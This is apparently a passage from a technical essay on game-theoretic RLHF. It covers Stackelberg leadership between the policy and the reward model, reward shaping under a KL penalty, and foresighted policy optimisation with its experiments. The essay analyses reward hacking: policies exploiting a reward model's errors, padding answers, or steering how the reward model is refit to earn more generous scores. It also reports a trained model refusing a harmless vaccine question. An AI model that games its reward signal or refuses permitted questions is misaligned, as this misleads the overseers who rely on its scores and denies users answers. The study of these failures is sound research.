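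In a zero-sum game the steering term vanishes at every smooth interior equilibrium. The follower has chosen its reply so that a small change no longer affects its own payoff, and since the leader's payoff is the exact negative, a small change no longer affects the leader's either. The first-order conditions are then identical. Even so, the equilibria can differ, as Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) show in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, with the function

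f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

The leader chooses x to minimise f, and the follower chooses y to maximise it. At x = 0, y = 0 both partial derivatives are zero. If y stays at zero, the leader can lower f from 0 to −1 by moving to x = 1, so the point is not a Nash equilibrium. But the follower's best reply to x is 2.5x, so it would answer x = 1 with y = 2.5 and raise f to 5.25. This is worse for the leader than f = 0, and the leader's best commitment is therefore x = 0. A Nash equilibrium requires f to curve upwards in x with y fixed, while a Stackelberg equilibrium requires f to curve upwards along the path of the follower's replies, which is a weaker condition in a zero-sum game.

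The distinction disappears if a zero-sum game has a saddle point, a pair (x\*, y\*) such that

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x and y

This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium for such a game. If the leader commits to x\*, the left inequality means f cannot exceed f(x\*, y\*). If it commits to any other x, the follower can reply with y\*, and the right inequality means f is then at least as high. So x\* is also the leader's best commitment, and the same reasoning applies if the other player leads. The order of moves therefore doesn't affect either player's payoff. If the follower has several best replies to x\*, some of them may not form a Nash equilibrium with it, but the leader's payoff is the same.

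Finite zero-sum games have a saddle point in mixed strategies. Continuous zero-sum games also have a saddle point if the strategy sets are bounded, closed and convex, and f is convex in x and concave in y. Games between neural networks fit neither case, because their payoffs are neither convex nor concave in the networks' parameters. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, give this as one reason the two equilibria differ when developers train a neural-network agent against an adversary that disturbs its environment. They prefer the Stackelberg equilibrium because developers fix the agent's policy before it faces the conditions that test it.

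The usual form of RLHF is not zero-sum, so none of these guarantees covers it. The equilibria do overlap in some general-sum games. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if a leader's best mixed commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. The result holds for non-degenerate games, in which, among other things, no single action has two equally good replies. If the leader could do better with another action against the same reply, it could gain by moving a small amount of probability to that action without changing the reply, so the original commitment would not have been the best one. This argument requires the reply to stay the same when the leader's strategy changes slightly. A reward model's parameters usually change with any shift in its training data, so the argument does not carry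 over to the example of the pages.

The two equilibria can also overlap in patrol games, which are a larger class. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), a defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy when an attacker can hit only one target and the permitted patrols satisfy a condition on how they can be cut down. The result can fail without that condition, and it failed in a relatively large share of the paper's test games when the attacker could hit several targets at a time. Overlap in general-sum games therefore depends on details of the game's structure, which nobody has established for co-training.

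### Games with no Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium may also fail to exist. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where one player again chooses x to lower f and the other chooses y to raise it. Given the other's choice, the first player can always bring the sine to −1 and the second can always bring it to 1, so at every pair (x, y) at least one of them could do better by changing their choice.

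The sine game does have a Stackelberg equilibrium, but it gives the leader no guidance: if the first player leads, the sine ends at 1 whatever x they choose. For zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever f is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded. Under the same assumptions, a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed only if players may randomise. *Adaptive Learning in Two-Player Stackelberg Games with Application to Network Security* (2021) also describes the standard conditions for a Stackelberg action as much weaker than those for a Nash equilibrium. Where no exact Stackelberg action exists, the paper adds, a leader can often get as close as it likes to the corresponding cost.

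Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an example of this problem in machine learning. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random noise into images or other data, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. The generator is like the policy in co-training and the discriminator is like the reward model, except that the GAN game is zero-sum. If the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, a Nash equilibrium exists. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, study the more realistic case in which it can't. They prove that several standard kinds of GAN have no Nash equilibrium in a simple setting where the data follow a normal distribution and a constraint on the generator keeps its output less spread out than the data.

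One of their cases, a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN, can be checked by hand. The real data are numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator outputs w · z + u, where z is a standard normal random number and w lies between −1 and 1. The discriminator is any function D whose slope stays between −1 and 1. The discriminator's payoff is the average of D on real data minus its average on generated data, and the generator tries to minimize this difference.

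The generator's best commitment is the widest centred curve it can produce, with w = 1 and u = 0. Real data still lie further from zero on average, so the discriminator's best reply is D(x) = |x|. With that discriminator fixed, the generator can raise its score without limit by increasing u, which moves its output away from zero. No Nash equilibrium can exist, because in a zero-sum game the generator's strategy in any Nash equilibrium must also be its best commitment, and here it gains by deviating from that commitment. If the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, the discriminator replies with −|x|, the generator cannot improve its score by deviating, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this case too, so a generator's inability to match the data does not by itself determine whether a Nash equilibrium exists.

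They also ran the deviation test on real networks. They trained three standard GAN designs on two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium the generator could not have improved its objective. In all six runs the objective, which the generator minimizes, fell quickly from the start, while the pictures lost their quality completely. This is the same effect as the jump to 8.89 pages. The experiment is good evidence that these successful runs had not stopped at Nash equilibria. It's weaker evidence that they had reached Stackelberg equilibria, because a run that had not converged would also fail the test.

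A similar difficulty arises when developers train image classifiers to withstand tampered inputs. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, write that Nash equilibria don't exist for networks of a fixed structure, and prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the classifier leads. Earlier proofs that Nash equilibria exist had assumed that players choose from convex sets of probability distributions or from very broad sets of functions, and neither assumption holds when a developer trains one network of a fixed size.

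Farnia and Ozdaglar treat subgame perfection in the sequential game as the right standard for GANs, and they propose a compromise for training called *proximal equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which the discriminator may re-optimise after the generator moves but is penalised for how far it moves. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the result as a spectrum, which runs from Nash equilibrium, where the penalty grows without limit and the discriminator cannot move, to Stackelberg equilibrium, where the penalty shrinks to zero and the discriminator can re-optimise freely.

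Counting only a fraction k of the steering term places the policy that chooses a length on a similar scale. The length then settles at θ = 4/(1.25 + k), which is 3.2 pages for k = 0 and 1.78 for k = 1. With k = ½, the length is 2.29 pages and true utility is 3.92, so in this example a policy that accounts for half of the reward model's response gets almost all of the improvement in true utility.

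## Who should lead, the language model or the reward model?

The policy led in the page-length example, but the definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium allows either order. With the policy leading, the developer maximises J, the policy's score minus its penalty, given that the reward model will reply by minimising its error L. If the reward model leads, the levels swap and the developer solves

maximise G(φ, θ\*(φ)) over φ, where θ\*(φ) maximises J(θ, φ) over θ

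G is the goal that the developer sets for the reward model as leader. It could be accuracy, in which case G is −L, or true utility. The two choices lead to very different reward models.

### The policy leads

Letting the policy lead fits iterated RLHF, in which developers refit the reward model to the latest policy's outputs. *STA-RLHF* (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024), short for Stackelberg Aligned RLHF, uses this order and puts the policy and reward updates into one bilevel loop. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists STA-RLHF among several methods in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. Gauthier and colleagues build on the same formulation when they add the steering term to the policy's gradient. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lets the policy lead, but against a worst-case distribution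 of preferences.

The main advantage of having the language model lead is that the follower's task is easy. Fitting a reward model to labelled comparisons is supervised learning, and with suitable regularisation it can have a single solution, which gives the language model a definite response to train against. A policy trained to account for the refit also gains nothing from an exploit that the refit will remove. In the page example, accounting for the refit raised true utility from 2.56 to 3.95.

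The drawback of letting the language model lead is that its payoff is still the reward model's score. If refitting cannot remove some of the reward model's errors, a policy that anticipates the refit can exploit them. The policy that padded half its answers did this by writing just enough plain ones to keep the reward model's scores high.

### The reward model leads

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) puts the reward on the upper level. The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning against a given reward. The upper level, also called the designer level, evaluates the resulting policy and adjusts the reward's parameters.

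One objection to the usual refit is that it treats the comparisons of the policy's behaviour as fixed data, even though a different reward would have produced a different policy and so different comparisons. The gradient for the reward's parameters should include this effect, which ordinary refitting omits. The omitted term is the steering term with the roles of the two models reversed.

Implicit differentiation gives the slope of the policy's reply from the second derivatives of J, just as it gave the slope of the reward model's reply from the second derivatives of L. In the page example, the policy replies to a rate of φ points per page by writing 4φ pages, so the slope is 4.

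*PARL*'s algorithm, A-PARL, takes a fixed number of policy-gradient steps to approximate the best reply, estimates the upper-level gradient there, moves the reward's parameters one step and repeats. *PARL* proves that the average squared size of the upper-level gradient over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the policy's best reply is unique and that the algorithm can obtain the required derivatives exactly. A gradient that approaches zero guarantees only a reward that small changes don't improve, which may not be the best possible one.

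They tested A-PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program replaced the human teacher and compared pairs of behaviours using the true reward, with some deliberate mistakes. A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-based methods. After 500,000 steps, the robot trained with A-PARL was opening the door, while one trained with the earlier method PEBBLE got stuck. These results support including the missing term, at least for small control policies. For a language model with eight billion parameters, the full matrix of second derivatives would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and Wang, Lin and colleagues consider it impractical to obtain.

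Letting the reward model lead has an advantage that doesn't depend on this algorithm. Garrido-Merchán lists moving first and writing the payoff rules as separate ways one party can change an interaction. A leading reward model does both, because its scores are part of the payoff that the policy maximises. Fixing the reward model first also gives the policy a fixed target, which suits ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer needs to anticipate the policy's response only when designing the reward, and can leave the policy's training unchanged.

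What this achieves depends on G. In its general form, *PARL* lets the designer choose any measure of the policy's behaviour as G. For RLHF, however, *PARL* defines G as the log-probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's choices, averaged over comparisons of the policy's own behaviour. This measures how well the reward model predicts human judgements of the behaviour it brings about, and those predictions can be accurate even if the behaviour is mediocre.

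### Aiming for accuracy or for true utility

In the page example, a policy that replies with θ = 4φ pages gets a score of φθ = 4φ², and its answer has true utility 4θ − θ² = 16φ − 16φ².

Suppose the reward model leads and aims for accuracy. The gap between score and true utility is 20φ² − 16φ, which for positive φ is zero only at φ = 0.8. The policy then writes 3.2 pages, as in the Nash equilibrium. The reward model's loss there is already zero, so leading can't improve its accuracy, and true utility stays at 2.56. The loss is also only 0.012 at φ = 0.01, but this solution is degenerate. The policy writes just a twenty-fifth of a page, so the reward model has little to misjudge.

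If the leader instead maximises true utility, 16φ − 16φ², it commits to φ = 0.5. The policy then writes two pages, and true utility reaches its maximum of 4. The reward model gives this answer a score of only 1.

| | Points per page φ | Pages θ | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy leads | 2.22 | 1.78 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Reward model leads, aiming for accuracy | 0.80 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
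| Reward model leads, aiming for true utility | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The estimate of 1 is badly wrong, but a reward of half a point per page gives the policy exactly the right incentive. At two pages, the penalty for writing more also rises by half a point per page, so the policy stops there.

Accuracy isn't optimal even for a reward model flexible enough to copy true utility at every length, which the single-parameter model can't do. If the reward exactly matched the true utility, 4y − y², the penalty would hold the policy at 1.78 pages, with a true utility of 3.95. A reward of 4y − 0.875y² offsets the penalty, so the policy's payoff equals true utility and it writes two pages. This reward overrates the two-page answer by half a point. The leader has to distort the reward because the policy also responds to the penalty.

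### Correcting for the KL penalty

Wang, Lin and colleagues make this argument for language models, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, and the reward multiplies it by some factor. Any bias in the reference model therefore carries over unless the reward is strong enough to reverse it.

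In one example, the reference model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the reward equals the user's true values, the one-point gap multiplies the odds of a neutral answer by e, or about 2.7. The policy still gives the left-leaning answer 77% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. A reward of 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one multiplies the odds by about 20. The policy then gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and average utility rises to 1.69, although these rewards misstate the user's values.

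A larger gap would help further in this example, but in practice the user's utility is estimated by a learned reward model, r_U. Pushing the policy far from the reference model risks reward hacking or incoherent text. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B, so no response can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

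Within those limits, the best reward is provably a threshold rule. For each prompt, the leader gives the full reward B to every response whose r_U is above a threshold m\* and nothing to every response below it. The threshold equals the average r_U of the responses that the policy produces under this same reward.

The threshold arises because raising the reward of one response draws probability from all the others. This raises the average if that response is better than the current average and lowers it if the response is worse. Every above-average response should therefore get the highest reward the bound allows, and every below-average response the lowest.

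The threshold depends on how far the policy can move, as an invented example with three responses shows. The responses have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If B/β is 1, the best threshold is about 0.81, and the middle response gets full reward. If B/β is 3, the policy can move much further towards the best response, so the threshold rises to 1.48 and the middle response gets no reward, although its utility hasn't changed.

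To estimate the threshold for a real prompt, the method samples responses from the reference model and scores them with r_U. It then searches for the value m that equals the average score when responses at or above m count exp(B/β) times as much as the rest. A hard cut-off would make the reward jump when a score changes slightly, so Wang, Lin and colleagues use a smooth version:

r(x, y) = B / (1 + exp(−α · (r_U(x, y) − m\*(x))))

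A larger α makes the transition sharper. At α = 0, every response gets the same reward and the policy stays at the reference model. As α grows, the reward approaches the optimal threshold.

Their experiments apply the rule at inference time, changing the probabilities of the next words while the model itself stays fixed. They used two existing methods. ARGS scores the most likely next tokens with the reward model at each step, and controlled decoding uses a trained predictor of the finished response's reward. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and the prompts came from HH-RLHF and SHP, two collections of human preference data. For each test, they tuned the strength of the reward for the unshaped method and kept it for the shaped one. The table gives the average r_U of the responses with ARGS.

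| Prompts and model | Reference model | ARGS | ARGS with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| SHP, Qwen | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| SHP, Llama | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

With controlled decoding, shaping raised Qwen's average from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP. Controlled decoding did not improve on the Llama reference model even without shaping, so the paper leaves those results out. Simple measures of diversity and coherence barely changed.

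The position of the threshold also matters. On SHP with Qwen, the calculated threshold gave 3.40 with ARGS and 3.37 with controlled decoding. A smooth threshold at the plain average of the sampled scores gave 3.30 and 3.18, and capping the original rewards at B gave 3.29 and 2.96.

These averages come from the same reward model that guided the generation of the responses, so they can't rule out reward hacking. As a further check, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated the shaped method's response as better or equal in 66.8% of comparisons with the unshaped methods, on average. That figure counts ties as successes, which makes it weaker evidence than it sounds. Two equally good methods that tied on a third of the prompts would each get about 67%.

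The results are good evidence that an accurate reward is not the best one to give a model under a KL penalty. They are weaker evidence about co-training, because the reward model commits once and is never refit, and the language model's weights don't change. Wang, Lin and colleagues leave using the rule during training to future work.

### The same choice in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers had already compared the two orders for robots. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) studies a policy that trains inside a learned model of its environment. The policy maximises its reward in the learned model, and the learned model minimises its prediction error on data the policy collects. Like a reward model, the learned model is reliable only near its training data.

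When the policy leads, the algorithm refits the learned model thoroughly to recent data and then improves the policy a little. When the model leads, the algorithm optimises the policy thoroughly and then updates the model cautiously, in practice by training for a few passes on all the data so far. Both versions improved steadily on four simulated tasks, including turning a pen in a robotic hand, and the policy-led version learned faster.

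Two methods without a leader did worse. When both players took small simultaneous steps, they eventually succeeded almost every time, but learned much more slowly. When both moved all the way to their best responses, training made no consistent progress. The page example has the same problem, with each swing four times as large as the last. If the rate starts at 0.9, the policy writes 3.6 pages and the refit lowers the rate to 0.4. The policy then cuts its answers to 1.6 pages, the refit raises the rate to 2.4, and the policy writes 9.6 pages.

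*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) applies the same two orders to a game that is closer to RLHF. A reward function learns to rank an expert's behaviour above the policy's, and the policy learns to maximise this reward. The reward function trains on the current policy's behaviour when the policy leads, and on the behaviour of every policy so far when the reward function leads. Neither order was consistently better. Across five simulated locomotion tasks, on a scale where the expert scores 100, average scores ranged from 87 to 99 with the policy leading and from 93 to 101 with the reward function leading.

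Who led mattered more when conditions changed partway through training, though the two papers' results seem to conflict. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the policy-led version recovered faster when they changed the length of a robot's forearm, while the model-led version recovered faster when they moved the robot's goals. Sikchi and colleagues found that the policy-led version adapted faster when the expert began hopping backwards, while the reward-led version adapted faster when they made the robot 20% heavier.

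But the learned model in the first paper predicts how the robot moves, and the reward in the second represents what the expert wants. In both papers, the policy-led version did better when what the other player had to learn changed. It refits that player to recent data, while the opposite order keeps old data that is now misleading. When something else changed, the older data was still useful. By analogy, a policy-led method should suit RLHF when people's preferences shift. If preferences are stable, keeping old comparisons makes more sense, as Wolf and colleagues found in their experiments with iterated reward models.

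Both papers leave out the steering term. Their "leader" is the player that changes slowly, and it doesn't calculate how its changes will affect the other's reply. In the page example, either order would then settle at 3.2 pages, the Nash equilibrium. Rajeswaran and colleagues' theorem is also about approximate Nash equilibria. Their experiments therefore show that it helps to have one player move slowly while the other keeps up, but they don't show which Stackelberg equilibrium is better.

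### What decides the order

A follower has to observe the leader's choice, and the policy can do this better than the reward model can. A following policy can get a score for every response it produces during training, whereas a following reward model learns only from the responses that people label. If an exploit appears in one response in 10,000 and annotators see 2,000 responses, there is only about an 18% chance that any of those responses contains it. When the policy leads, refitting the reward model may therefore fail to remove the exploit.

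The reward model is also better able to commit within a single training run, because developers can freeze it. To keep that commitment, they have to leave it frozen even when it looks wrong. In the page example, a developer might notice that the reward model gives a score of 1 to answers worth 4 and refit it. The rate would rise from 0.5 to 2, the policy's best response would be eight pages, and true utility would fall from 4 to −32. If the developer plans to refit the reward model regularly, it can't lead, and the policy's updates should anticipate the refits.

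The hardest condition to meet is that the leader's objective must represent what people want. If the reward model leads and maximizes accuracy, it doesn't meet this condition. If the policy leads and maximizes its score, it meets the condition only to the extent that refitting the reward model keeps the score accurate. A designer who leads and maximizes true utility does meet it, but needs a better measure of true utility than the reward model being designed. Careful human evaluation of a few hundred finished responses might work, because although it is too slow to use at every training step, it could guide the choice of reward.

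Without such a measure, letting the reward model lead can make its errors worse. The threshold rule gives the full reward B to any response that r_U wrongly places well above the threshold, however small the original mistake. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that their method is robust to noise in r_U, but a consistent error, such as overrating flattery, would push many responses over the threshold. If the policy leads, each refit of the reward model can include new human judgements of the policy's current responses, which gives people a chance to correct the error.

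## What is lost when the language model ignores how its reward model will change?

Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out the steering term, so it ignores how the policy's responses will change the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission makes iterated RLHF fail, and they propose a way to restore the term. They published the paper in May 2026 and later revised its method and main experiment. In their analysis, the policy is the leader and the steering term breaks down into contributions from individual responses, so one can check which responses would be rewarded for their effect on the reward model.

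### How one response moves the reward model

Suppose developers have fitted a reward model to the policy's responses, so that its parameters φ\* give the lowest loss L. Now they give one response y to a prompt x slightly more weight, by adding ε times its own error ℓ(x, y; φ) to the loss. The best parameters shift a little. The *influence function* is the rate of this shift per unit of ε:

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y; φ\*)

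Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the response's error with respect to φ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 to trace a model's predictions back to its training data.

If the loss is half the squared error, ∇ℓ equals (r − U) · ∇r, where r is the response's score, U is its true utility and ∇r is the gradient of the score. A response with exactly the right score therefore has no influence on the reward model. Extra weight on a response lowers its score if it is overrated and raises it if it is underrated. The reward model's parameters shift less in directions where the loss curves sharply.

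A change in the policy works like a change in these weights, because it makes some responses more common in the reward model's training data and others rarer. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the slope of the reward model's best response is an average of influence functions:

dφ\*/dθ = E[ I(x, y) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)ᵀ ]

The factor ∇log π_θ is the direction in which θ must move to make the response more likely.

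### The steering term as an extra reward

The steering term multiplies this slope by the effect of φ on the policy's payoff. The KL penalty does not depend on φ, so that effect is just ḡ, the average of ∇r over the policy's responses. The product is

E[ ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ]

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. An ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with the response's score in place of the brackets. The two can therefore be added, and the sum is the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward:

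r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

Gauthier and colleagues call r̃ the implicit effective reward. The added part is the rate at which the average score of the policy's responses would rise if the response being scored had more weight in the reward model's training. A policy trained on r̃, with the usual KL penalty, follows the total derivative. Gauthier and colleagues derive the same result for pairwise comparisons, where the error is the gap between the predicted and actual probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy.

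In the page-length example, the policy writes 3.2 pages at the Nash equilibrium and the reward model gives 0.8 points per page. For an answer of y pages, the correction adds an extra reward equal to the reward model's error on that answer multiplied by −y/3.2.

| Pages | Score | Extra reward | Effective reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.40 | +0.56 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 3.2 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
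| 3.5 | 2.80 | −1.15 | 1.65 | 1.75 |

The score rises with length while true utility falls. With the extra reward added, the effective reward also falls with length, and near 3.2 pages it follows true utility closely.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for a failure of iterated RLHF without the steering term, in which the policy moves towards responses with high scores and low quality, and retraining fails to bring it back. In their account, ordinary reward hacking draws the policy towards overrated responses in regions where the reward model has little data. By the time retraining has corrected the scores there, the policy has moved into another poorly covered region. The experiment by Baldo and colleagues looked similar, since most of the exploits seen after they patched the old ones were new.

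The abstract makes the stronger claim that feedback on the exploited responses reinforces the reward model's errors. This seems less likely when the labels are accurate, because refitting lowers the score of an overrated response. It could happen if the reward model is too small to fit every region of the response space at once, so that correcting one response makes the scores of others less accurate.

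The proof of a bad resting point covers a simple case. The policy outputs a list of numbers, the reward model scores it with a weighted sum, and true utility peaks at one target. In each round, the policy moves to its exact best response, and the reward model takes one training step on that single output. This step scales all the weights by the same factor, so the policy stays on the line where it started. Under the conditions of the proposition, it settles beyond the best point on that line. This result comes partly from the omitted term and partly from the setup, since a weighted sum cannot represent a peak and one output per round gives the reward model no information about other directions.

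The evidence doesn't show that leaving out the steering term always leads to collapse, although Gauthier and colleagues describe the omission in their conclusion as "inevitably driving the system toward alignment collapse". Wolf and colleagues also left out the term, and their reward models became more robust from round to round.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds a correction R to the policy's objective:

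J_FPO = J + γ · E[R(x, y)]

The weight γ sets the strength of the correction term R. If R is ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ and γ is 1, the policy follows the total derivative. This exact correction is impractical for a large reward model because it requires the inverse of H.

To get a first-order version, Gauthier and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix, ḡ with the gradient of the response's own score, and the refitted parameters φ\* with the current ones. For squared error, the correction becomes

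R̃(x, y) = −(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the gradient. It is proportional to the amount by which one training step on a response would change that response's own score. An existing method called TracIn estimates influence in the same way, and it needs only one extra gradient per response. A response that scores 5 but is worth 3 gets a penalty of 2‖∇r‖², while one that scores 3 but is worth 5 gets a bonus of the same form.

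This correction needs the true utility of every response it is applied to, which developers don't have. Some algebra shows how much that matters. If k stands for γ‖∇r‖², the corrected reward is

r + γR̃ = (1 − k) · r + k · U

The policy trains on a mixture of the reward model's score and the right answer. Access to the right answer should improve the policy, whether or not it helps to anticipate how the reward model will change.

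The revised paper therefore adds a *lookahead* correction, which estimates the reward model's error from its recent changes. Developers keep a copy of the reward model from just before its latest update. If the update reduced the margin by which a response beats the reference response, the old margin was probably too large, and the correction penalises that response; if the margin grew, the response gets a bonus. The correction needs no preference labels for the responses it scores, although the method still learns from the labels used to train the reward model.

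An earlier version of the paper used a cruder substitute, −‖∇r‖², which drops the error from the formula. It penalises underrated responses as well as overrated ones, so it steers the policy away from any response that would change the reward model much, including those people could use to correct it.

### Simulations with a known true utility

Two simulations test the first-order correction in settings where true utility is a known formula. In the smaller one, the policy outputs 50 numbers, only three of which affect true utility, and the reward model is again a weighted sum. Under standard training, the policy used the 47 irrelevant numbers more and more over 300 rounds, and true utility fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the optimum. But with γ at 0.1, the mixing weight k is 1.2 at the optimum, so the policy was maximising true utility almost directly by then.

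The larger simulation has ten dimensions. True utility is 10 · exp(−0.2d²), where d is the distance from a target point, so it is 10 at the target, about 8.2 one unit away and 1.7 three units away. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and then adds five new samples to the reward model's training data, which holds only the latest 50. The standard policy first approached the target and then drifted away, while the corrected one converged on it. The result held across five random seeds.

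Gauthier and colleagues then varied the conditions under which standard training failed. Widening both of the reward model's hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated the collapse. Raising the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every sample, which came to 20,000 by the end, let standard training approach the optimum even with the small reward model.

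The policy recovered with either the larger reward model or the full history, even though it still ignored the steering term, so ignoring that term does harm only when the reward model is too small or is trained on too little of the earlier data. The benefit of keeping the full history agrees with Wolf and colleagues, whose best design combined the preference data from all rounds. A developer with a large reward model and complete records might therefore gain little from anticipating how the reward model will change. It is unknown how large the reward model must be for language, because true utility there is far more complicated than a single peak in ten dimensions.

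The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and so has exactly one lowest point. In the same simulation, Gauthier and colleagues computed the curvature at 81 points during training and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point, which violates the assumption. Without strong convexity, the reward model may have several best responses or none nearby.

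They also compared the steering gradient computed with and without the inverse of H. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This supports one of the substitutions but gives less support to the theory, because where the loss curves downwards, the inverse of H no longer describes how a fully fitted reward model would change.

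### A test on a small language model

For the language model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights. For the reward model, they used a version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, that others had already trained on human preferences, and updated only its last layer.

Training ran for 500 iterations, with one prompt each:

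1. The policy writes eight candidate responses of at most 32 tokens, which is about two dozen words.
2. Standard training selects the candidate with the highest score, and FPO selects the one with the highest sum of score and correction.
3. The selected response goes into the policy's training, which makes it more likely.
4. A stand-in for human judgement compares the response with a reference response, and the comparison goes into the reward model's training.

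The finished models then answered TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers in pairs, without labels showing which model wrote each one. The table sums the paper's separate results for factual and adversarial questions.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
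| First-order FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| First-order against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is a clear difference, but the comparison favours FPO. The first-order correction used the stand-in's judgements of all eight candidates for each prompt, 4,000 in total, while standard training used only the 500 comparisons of selected responses. A fairer test would give standard training the other 3,500 judgements, for instance to train its reward model.

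Lookahead FPO had no such advantage, so its 54.6% is more direct evidence for foresight, though much weaker. With ties counted as half a win, the share is 52.5%. On factual questions, the result was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.037), but a two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.074. On the 59 adversarial questions, the lead of 21 to 17 could easily be chance. Each model was also trained only once, so the tests don't account for variation between training runs.

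Lookahead FPO at least worked as designed. Its estimate of the reward model's overconfidence had the right sign for 92.7% of candidates, and for 99.6% of those with errors above the median. It changed which candidate won in 224 of the 500 iterations. All three models scored almost the same on general knowledge tests, with about 49% on MMLU.

The stand-in for human judgement is a more serious problem than the sample size. It was a frozen copy of the Llama model that the policy started from, and it measured "true utility" as the probability it assigned to the response, averaged over tokens. Responses that the original model was likely to write therefore scored well, whether or not they were true. This resembles a KL penalty, which also keeps a policy near its starting point. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from changing the original model less. Including the original model in the comparisons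 would have tested this, but it was left out.

Some of the gain may also come from caution, because the judge was told to penalize confident false statements and the paper's examples include several refusals by the first-order FPO model. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, that model declined to answer, while the standard model correctly replied that none do. In an earlier version of the paper, the judge was Llama-3.3-70B, which called 485 of the 817 comparisons between first-order FPO and standard training a tie. First-order FPO won 56.6% of the rest. The cruder correction in that version won 140 comparisons against standard training and lost 135.

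Training only the last layer brings the experiment closer to the theory, because a pairwise loss is convex in the weights of a final linear layer. But it also means that the reward model can only reweight features it already computes, whereas developers who retrain a whole reward model can also change those features. The experiment ran on one laptop in about ten hours, and Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

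### When foresight pays for errors

None of this touches the main objection to foresight. A leading policy maximises the score that it will receive after the reward model has adapted. One way to raise that score is to write better responses, and another is to write responses that will make the reward model more generous. The formula for the extra reward shows when each way pays. For squared error, it is

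⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ = −(r − U) · ⟨ḡ, H⁻¹∇r⟩

The first factor is the reward model's error on this response. The second is positive if training that raises this response's score also raises the policy's average score. In that case the term corrects errors, because overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. If the second factor is negative, the term does the opposite, and the policy gets extra reward for a response that the reward model overrates.

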